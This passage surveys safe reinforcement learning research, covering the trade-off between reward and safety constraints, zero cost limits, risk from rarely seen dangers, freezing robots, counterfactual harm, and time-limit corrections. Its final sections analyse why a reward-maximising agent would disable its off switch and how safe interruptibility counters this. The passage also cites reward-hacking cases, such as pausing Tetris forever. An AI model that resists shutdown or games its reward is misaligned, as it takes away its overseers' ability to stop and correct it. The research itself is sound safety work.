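An agent can also be made safer with almost no loss of reward when there is another way to do the task. In Point Push, a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards that it can drive around. FOCOPS matched plain PPO's reward there with about a tenth of the constraint cost. In one recorded episode of Point Goal, a robot trained with plain PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while one trained with CRPO drove around most of the hazards and reached 31.

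### When safety costs reward

Reward falls most in tasks that reward the behaviour the safety limit forbids. In Humanoid Velocity, the robot earns more reward by running faster, but each step above the speed limit adds cost. In Point Circle, a robot earns reward for circling at a set distance from the centre, and at level 3 plain PPO circled outside the permitted area for an entire recorded episode. A safe agent must follow a tighter loop, which earns less reward.

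Part of the loss comes from excessive caution. On level 3 of Humanoid Velocity, the best safe method, PPOPID, scored 903 with a cost of 4.2, far below the limit of 25. CRPO scored 2,846 with a cost of 36.3. A policy with a cost at the limit might therefore have scored much higher than PPOPID.

Safety limits can also appear to reduce performance when the task is simply hard to learn. On the hardest Spider Lift task, a six-legged robot must walk without letting four of its feet touch the ground. All the methods that met this limit received almost no reward. The robot may still be able to walk on two legs, but none of these methods found a way to do it.

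Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising the limit to 35 increased reward. Results at a lenient limit therefore underestimate how much a strict one would reduce reward.

### When safety does not improve

A safety term with too little weight does little to change the agent's choices. PPOCost gives each unit of cost the same weight as a unit of reward. On level 2 of Point Push, it lowered the average cost only from 368 to 333, and the reward fell from 54.6 to 40.1.

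PPOSauté is sensitive to the factor by which it discounts the remaining budget, which the designer chooses. On the easiest Point Goal task, none of three values produced an agent that was both safe and useful. The cost was 99.8 with a factor of 0.95 and 93.6 with 0.99, close to plain PPO's 100.4. With 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −0.6.

A danger estimate can also fail to influence the decision, as probably happened with Ye and colleagues' override. In other cases, the objective can stop distinguishing large violations from very large ones, as with stochastic decision horizons.

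### Cost limits of zero

A limit of 25 allows some violations, but *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) reports that setting the limit to zero did not eliminate them on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. With a limit of 0.5, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier both reduced their average cost to 0.5 per episode. With a limit of zero, both still produced violations after training had settled.

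He and colleagues then tried two simple changes. First, they set the limit below zero, which no policy can meet. With a limit of −1, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward, while the Lagrangian method behaved as it had with a limit of zero. Second, they penalized the agent for every step that brought it closer to the nearest hazard. This made CPO safe but harmed its performance, while the Lagrangian method came close to zero violations and still earned a good reward.

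Their final remedy, AutoCost, searches for an extra cost automatically:

1. It creates 50 small neural networks at random. Each has 41 parameters and turns the robot's hazard sensor readings into an extra cost.
2. For each network, it trains one agent with CPO and another with the Lagrangian method, adding the extra cost to the original one.
3. It keeps the 10% of networks whose agents commit the fewest real violations. If more than 10% reach zero, it keeps those with the highest reward.
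4. It changes the surviving networks at random to create new candidates, and returns to step 2.

The search ran for seven rounds, or about 700 training runs if every round used 50 new candidates. The best network penalized the agent for being next to a hazard, which added a safety margin around the hazard. The agents' real violations reached zero, although the combined cost never did. Because the combined cost stayed above the limit, training always pushed the agents to become safer.

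He and colleagues reused this network to train new agents on other tasks. Both methods reached zero violations with a simple robot in four combinations of task and hazard, and with a wheeled robot in one. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method reached zero, but CPO never learned the task, with or without the extra cost. Reward usually fell, but the abstract does not mention this and describes performance as comparable to that of the original methods. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also removed the violations, but reward was lower than with the learned cost.

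"Zero violation" here means the average cost over five runs fell to zero in the training curves. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps, a run of about 10 million steps contained only about 10,000 episodes, many of them before the agent was safe. Even 10,000 episodes without a violation would support only a failure rate below 3 in 10,000.

In 2025, Wagner and colleagues repeated the zero-limit test on harder Safety Gymnasium tasks with ten constrained methods, plus their own method, SB-TRPO. The table gives results for level 2 of Point Goal, averaged over five training runs. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO.

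| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 79% | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |

With the safest method, violations still occurred in 12% of episodes. The comparison includes no unconstrained agent, so it does not show how much each method improved safety.

Wagner and colleagues explain why strict methods can learn little. Suppose an agent must pass a junction where one action earns the reward and the other is unsafe. Early in training, it sometimes picks the unsafe action. If every update must reduce cost as fast as possible, the quickest solution is to stop going to the junction, so the agent never learns to choose correctly there. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve 75% of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves some room to improve the reward.

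When a Lagrange multiplier enforces a cost limit of zero, the multiplier can rise but never fall, because cost is never negative. If it starts too low, the agent commits violations for a long time, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays overcautious. Wagner and colleagues add that violations become rare as an agent improves, so any method has little information for removing the last few.

### Dangers seen only a few times

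An agent that learns from existing records cannot collect more failures, so it may underestimate a danger that the records hardly cover. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues tested this in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026) with a simulated car on a grid. The shortcut to the goal takes 91 steps and crosses 12 hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. The detour takes 136 steps and has no crash risk. The car loses 1 point for each step and 40 for a crash, and gains 300 for reaching the goal.

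The shortcut ends in a crash 13.5% of the time, but its expected return is 169.4, compared with 164 for the detour. Raising the crash penalty from 40 to more than about 80 would make the detour better. A larger penalty only helps an agent that knows about the danger, though. If the records contain no crash in the hazard cells, the best single estimate of the crash probability is zero, so no penalty would change the agent's decision.

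Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that planned from the same records:

- One used the best single estimate for each cell, the number of crashes divided by the number of observations, and maximised expected return.
- Another used the same estimates but maximised the average return of the worst 10% of drives, the conditional value at risk described earlier.
- The third also looked at the worst 10%, but considered every crash probability reasonably compatible with the records and assumed the least favourable one.

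The range of compatible probabilities, called a credal set, contains every probability p under which the records are at least 15% as likely as under the best estimate. For a cell with k observations and no crashes, this means (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ 0.15. The largest compatible probability is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after 20. For large k, it is about 1.9/k. This is the rule of three with 15% in place of 5%.

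| Observations of each hazard cell | Best estimate, expected return | Best estimate, worst 10% | Credal set, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | Shortcut | Shortcut | Detour |
| 90 | Shortcut | Shortcut in 73% of data sets | Detour |
| 167 or more | Shortcut | Detour | Detour |

The second agent became safe somewhere between 90 and 167 observations per hazard cell, but Löhr and colleagues tested no values in between. With 167 observations for each of the 329 hazard cells, the records would contain about 660 crashes. With 90, about a third of the cells would still have no recorded crash, so the agent could often find a path that looked safe.

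The third agent never crashed, because its route avoided every hazard, but it gave up about 3% of the expected return. On a smaller map, where the shortcut crashed in 27% of drives, the safe route reduced the return more, from 20.4 to 14.

Assuming the worst helps only if the records cover the safe route well. Löhr and colleagues gave the agent 10,000 crash-free observations of every safe cell, so the highest crash probability consistent with those records was 2.5% for the safe route. With 100 observations per cell, it would have been about 92%, and the safe route would also have looked too dangerous.

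The rule also doesn't rank survival above everything else. If the agent knew the exact probabilities and the shortcut crashed in only 1% of drives, crashes would make up a tenth of the worst 10%. That group's average return would be about 180, so the agent would take the shortcut.

Löhr and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated hospital triage task with single decisions instead of a sequence. The training data contained only about six patients with an unusual form of sepsis. Using the credal set lowered the average loss in the worst outcomes from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. With 30 such patients, the ordinary estimate's average loss in the worst outcomes fell to 7.4, so using the credal set made less difference.

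### Real robots and changed conditions

Researchers have also tested some of the methods from earlier sections on real machines, but in too few trials to measure rare failures. Chane-Sane and colleagues made 160 attempts on Solo-12 with each version of their constraint method. That is enough to detect a large difference in success rate, though each version had only four trained policies. The wheeled robot trained with SAGE made only 80 runs.

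In simulated driving with normal traffic, FNI-RL and SAGE, the two methods based on a learned fear score, reduced collisions by 42% and 58% respectively compared with SAC. In adversarial traffic, FNI-RL's reduction fell to 34% while SAGE's grew to 70%, but both methods' collision rates were at least 50% higher than in normal traffic.

Other tests change the conditions only before training. Sharpless et al. added random disturbances to a simulated robot while the agents were learning, so the agents could adapt to them. He et al. transferred their learned cost to new tasks but trained new agents on those tasks. Neither test shows how a finished policy performs under conditions that were absent from its training.

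Real robots often rely on cameras, whereas most benchmark agents receive exact measurements of their own movement and of nearby hazards. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods, including plain PPO, learned a useful policy. On the other three, every method earned less reward than it had with exact measurements, and the constrained methods did not reliably stay within the limit.

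Starting from an agent trained without a limit did not reliably help either. Tomilin and colleagues continued training such agents with constrained methods on the hardest level of several tasks. Results improved for a two-legged robot that had to step around hazards, but with a robot arm reaching for a target, every method except FOCOPS ended up over the limit.

A danger estimate should become less certain when the inputs stop resembling the training data. Löhr and colleagues tested this with image classifiers instead of agents, using increasingly distorted pictures of blood cells. As accuracy fell, the probability ranges from earlier credal methods hardly widened, while those from their own method widened substantially. An agent using the earlier methods would have had little warning that its estimates had become unreliable.

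## When staying in operation is not the same as being safe

Many survival-first methods treat an early end to an episode as a failure and a completed episode as safe. The danger labels of Ye and colleagues depend entirely on this assumption. But an agent can complete an episode by doing nothing, or after injuring someone. An episode can also end early without a failure, because time ran out or a person switched the agent off.

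### Surviving by doing nothing

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games. It searched for button presses that increased certain numbers in the game's memory, which it had picked out from a recording of a person playing. In Tetris it stacked the blocks badly and never completed a line. Just before the next block would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) cites this as an example of why reward functions are hard to design. Pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble, where the program waited about 16 seconds until its search found a good move, then resumed and killed three monsters.

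A survival bonus can give a reinforcement learner a similar reason to stand still. Suppose standing still earns a reward of 1 per step with no risk of falling, while walking earns more but carries a 1% risk of falling at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking must earn about 2 per step to be the better choice. Without discounting, it must earn about 10 per step over a 1,000-step episode.

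In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) saw this behaviour in Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. When they trained it with PPO and no discounting, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. The bonus may not be the only cause, because the agent could not tell how much time was left, which also made its training unstable.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

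*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a similar problem in path planning. When a crowd is dense enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path normally exists.

Uncertain predictions can make a robot freeze, because the area where each pedestrian might be grows until no free space is left. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can also freeze when it predicts each person's path perfectly. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no way through. Real pedestrians would make room, so Trautman's planner predicts the movements of the robot and the people together.

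Trautman tested several robot planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall. A planner that ignored cooperation made the more cautious assumption, that nobody would make room for the robot, but behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. In one illustrated run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Stopping could also leave the robot stuck, because passers-by generally ignored it while it was moving but sometimes crowded round it when it stopped.

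These robots used planners rather than learned policies, but the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning agents often freeze too. *TASC* (2026), which presents a navigation method for service robots, still attributes freezing to planners that do not model how people make room for a robot.

### Progress requirements and survival targets

One remedy is to reward progress. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a learned policy chooses a point for the robot to follow so that it moves with a suitable group of people. A separate controller plans a short, collision-free path towards that point. The reward combines terms for reaching the goal, making progress and following the crowd. In any such reward, too much weight on progress can make the robot move unsafely, and too little leaves it frozen.

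A designer can also replace the aim of maximum survival with a target. Suppose a delivery robot has three options:

| Option | Chance of surviving | Chance of delivering |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot | 99.99% | 0% |
| Slow route | 99.9% | 95% |
| Fast route | 99% | 98% |

A robot that maximises only survival waits at the depot. It takes the slow route if it must deliver as often as possible while keeping its probability of survival at 99.5% or higher, or if it must maximise survival while delivering at least 90% of the time.

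The two rules differ when conditions get worse. If ice lowers survival on both routes to 95% and deliveries to 92%, the robot stays at the depot under the survival target but goes out under the progress requirement. Pan and colleagues' minimum probability of success and Chane-Sane and colleagues' speed constraint are both progress requirements.

### Harm that does not end the episode

A car that injures a cyclist by forcing them off the road and then drives on still counts as surviving under a survival objective. The injury would not affect Ye and colleagues' danger labels, because the episode would continue. The designer has to add such harm to the objective as a penalty or a failure.

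It is then unclear how much to penalise an agent for harm that it could not have prevented. If some violations are unavoidable, a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit of zero keeps rising and destabilises training. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, therefore count only the violations that a default policy, such as full braking, would have avoided or made less severe. They define the counterfactual harm in a state s as:

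H(s) = E[max(0, G_π − max(0, G_μ))]

G_π is the worst discounted violation that follows under the learned policy π. G_μ is the expected worst violation if the default policy μ had taken over in the same state, under the same or similar random events, such as the same road friction. The agent maximises return while keeping this harm at zero.

The earlier car, 24 metres from the wall, hits it at 4 m/s with full braking and at 20 m/s without braking. If we measure a violation by impact speed and ignore discounting, a policy that brakes fully has a harm of 0, and one that does not brake has a harm of 16. From 30 metres, full braking would prevent the crash, so not braking has a harm of 20.

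An agent that does no worse than the default on average can still introduce violations that the default would have avoided. Suppose the default causes a violation of 10 from one starting point and none from another. An agent that causes 4 from the first and 6 from the second has the same average. Counterfactual harm counts the 6 and does not offset it with the improvement from the first starting point.

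Vaskov and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover in a corridor with uncertain grip and a simulated tractor-trailer that had to park. Many of the vehicles started in states where the default policy could not avoid a violation. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached the goal safely from a state where the default policy would have stayed safe.

| Constraint | Rover: harm / success | Parking: harm / success |
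|---|---|---|
| No worse than the default on average | 6% / 96% | 23% / 79% |
| No worse than the default on average from each state | 5% / 97% | 14% / 90% |
| No counterfactual harm, by size | 5% / 96% | 11% / 93% |
| No counterfactual harm, by probability | 2% / 99% | 17% / 93% |

Two existing constrained methods caused harm in 6% and 9% of rover runs, and in 18% and 20% of parking runs. Neither version of the harm constraint was safer in both tasks. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that in parking, zero harm can require exactly full braking, which a policy with random actions rarely selects.

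The definition is only as strict as the default policy. If braking would not prevent a crash but steering would, an agent that brakes and crashes has caused no harm by this definition. Only one vehicle made decisions in the tests, so they do not show how well the method protects other road users.

### Harm hidden by an average

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to treatments that help most patients but make some worse off. They define the harm rate of an action a, compared with a reference action a′, as:

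HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

Here x is the patient's state and Y(a) is the outcome after action a, where higher is better. The agent maximises the outcome minus the harm rate weighted by β.

In one example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the time it is worse for the patient than medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate to 25%. At the second step, surgery improves the average outcome by 0.25 per patient but harms half of them, so medication is the better choice whenever β, the weight on harm, is above 0.5.

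Nobody can observe the harm rate directly, because a patient cannot receive both treatments at once. Li and colleagues estimate it from the average and spread of each outcome, plus an assumed correlation ρ between the two outcomes. Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5 and zero if ρ is 1. The data would look the same in all three cases, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

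The paper tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With different values of β and ρ, the harm-aware policies had harm rates of 6.5% to 13% and outcomes of 4.90 to 5.70. The harm rate fell by at least half, but the outcome also fell by 6% to 19%, more than the paper's description of "comparable" suggests. The formula depends on ρ, but the paper reports the same harm rate for the policy that ignored harm at every ρ, so the table does not show how much the assumption matters.

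Li and colleagues compare only the outcomes of the current step, so a treatment that helps this month and causes damage next year could have a low harm rate. Vaskov and colleagues also compare later outcomes.

### A time limit is not a failure

Training episodes often stop after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again from a different state. If the algorithm treats this cutoff as a terminal state, it counts future reward as zero from that point. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step with gamma at 0.99, the true value of continuing is 100. If the agent stays in one state and every episode stops after 200 steps, treating the cutoff as terminal has the same effect as a 0.5% chance of death per step and lowers the estimate to about 67.

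Pardo and colleagues correct this by using two learning targets:

at a real terminal state: r

otherwise, including at a time limit: r + γV(s′)

With this correction, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of only 200 steps. The corrected version of PPO clearly outperformed the ordinary one on Hopper and a two-legged walker.

The correction is wrong if the task actually ends at the time limit. In that case, Pardo and colleagues tell the agent how much time is left. Given 300 steps to travel as far as possible, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because a fall after the deadline was not penalized. It survived all 300 steps but ended in a state where it could not avoid falling.

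### The incentive to avoid being switched off

Without discounting, an agent that receives a reward of b per step loses b times the number of remaining steps if someone switches it off. If b is 1 and 800 steps remain, it loses 800. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an operator is about to press the switch, and the agent can disable it for a penalty of 5. Disabling the switch prevents an average loss of 8, so an agent that maximises return disables it. With a discount factor of 0.99, being switched off loses the agent about 100, or about 1 on average, so it leaves the switch alone.

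Any positive reward gives an agent an incentive to avoid being switched off, but survival-first training can strengthen it. If every early ending is penalised as a failure, the agent loses even more when an operator stops it. A danger score trained on early endings would also mark the steps before an authorised stop as dangerous. If rewards are mostly negative, the agent instead has a reason to get itself switched off.

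The correction for time limits removes the agent's loss from being stopped. Suppose an operator stops an agent that earns 1 per step just as it reaches a state worth 100. If the stop counts as terminal, the target for the last step is 1. If the algorithm values the episode as though it had continued, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as without the stop. Pardo and colleagues say their method is valid for any early ending that the environment did not cause, but they tested it only on time limits. The correction gives the agent no reason to keep its off switch working, so the agent might still disable a switch that gets in the way of its task.

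A stop can also contain information about danger. If an operator always stops a robot just before a cliff edge, the robot never experiences the fall. Valuing each episode as though it had continued may then lead the robot to assign a high value to walking on. The designer has to teach the danger separately, for example with a penalty for approaching the edge.

### What the interruption proofs cover

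Orseau and Armstrong study agents that continue to operate after an interruption. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. When it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, ignoring the walk outside. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it to carry boxes.

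To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as part of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, because its target uses the best next action even when an interruption forces a different one. Suppose a step gives a reward of 1, the best next action is worth 10 and the forced one is worth 0. With gamma at 0.9, the Q-learning target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Sarsa, the algorithm Yoshida used, learns from the action the agent takes, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states where interruptions are likely. Orseau and Armstrong make it safely interruptible by replacing the forced action in the target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

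This result does not cover a shutdown that the software records as a terminal state. Q-learning then has no next action to evaluate, so it learns the full loss from the shutdown. The proof also assumes a finite task in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent failure. The agent must also keep exploring, so it cannot obey every interruption from the start. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, it still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

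Orseau and Armstrong report no experiments, and neither they nor Pardo and colleagues trained an agent that could disable its own off switch. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made safely interruptible, and how an agent should prepare for a scheduled stop. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) note that earlier work assumed the agent perceives its environment perfectly. They also show that when an adversary can create dangerous situations, the designer must trade off the agent's chance of learning the best policy against its chance of escaping them.
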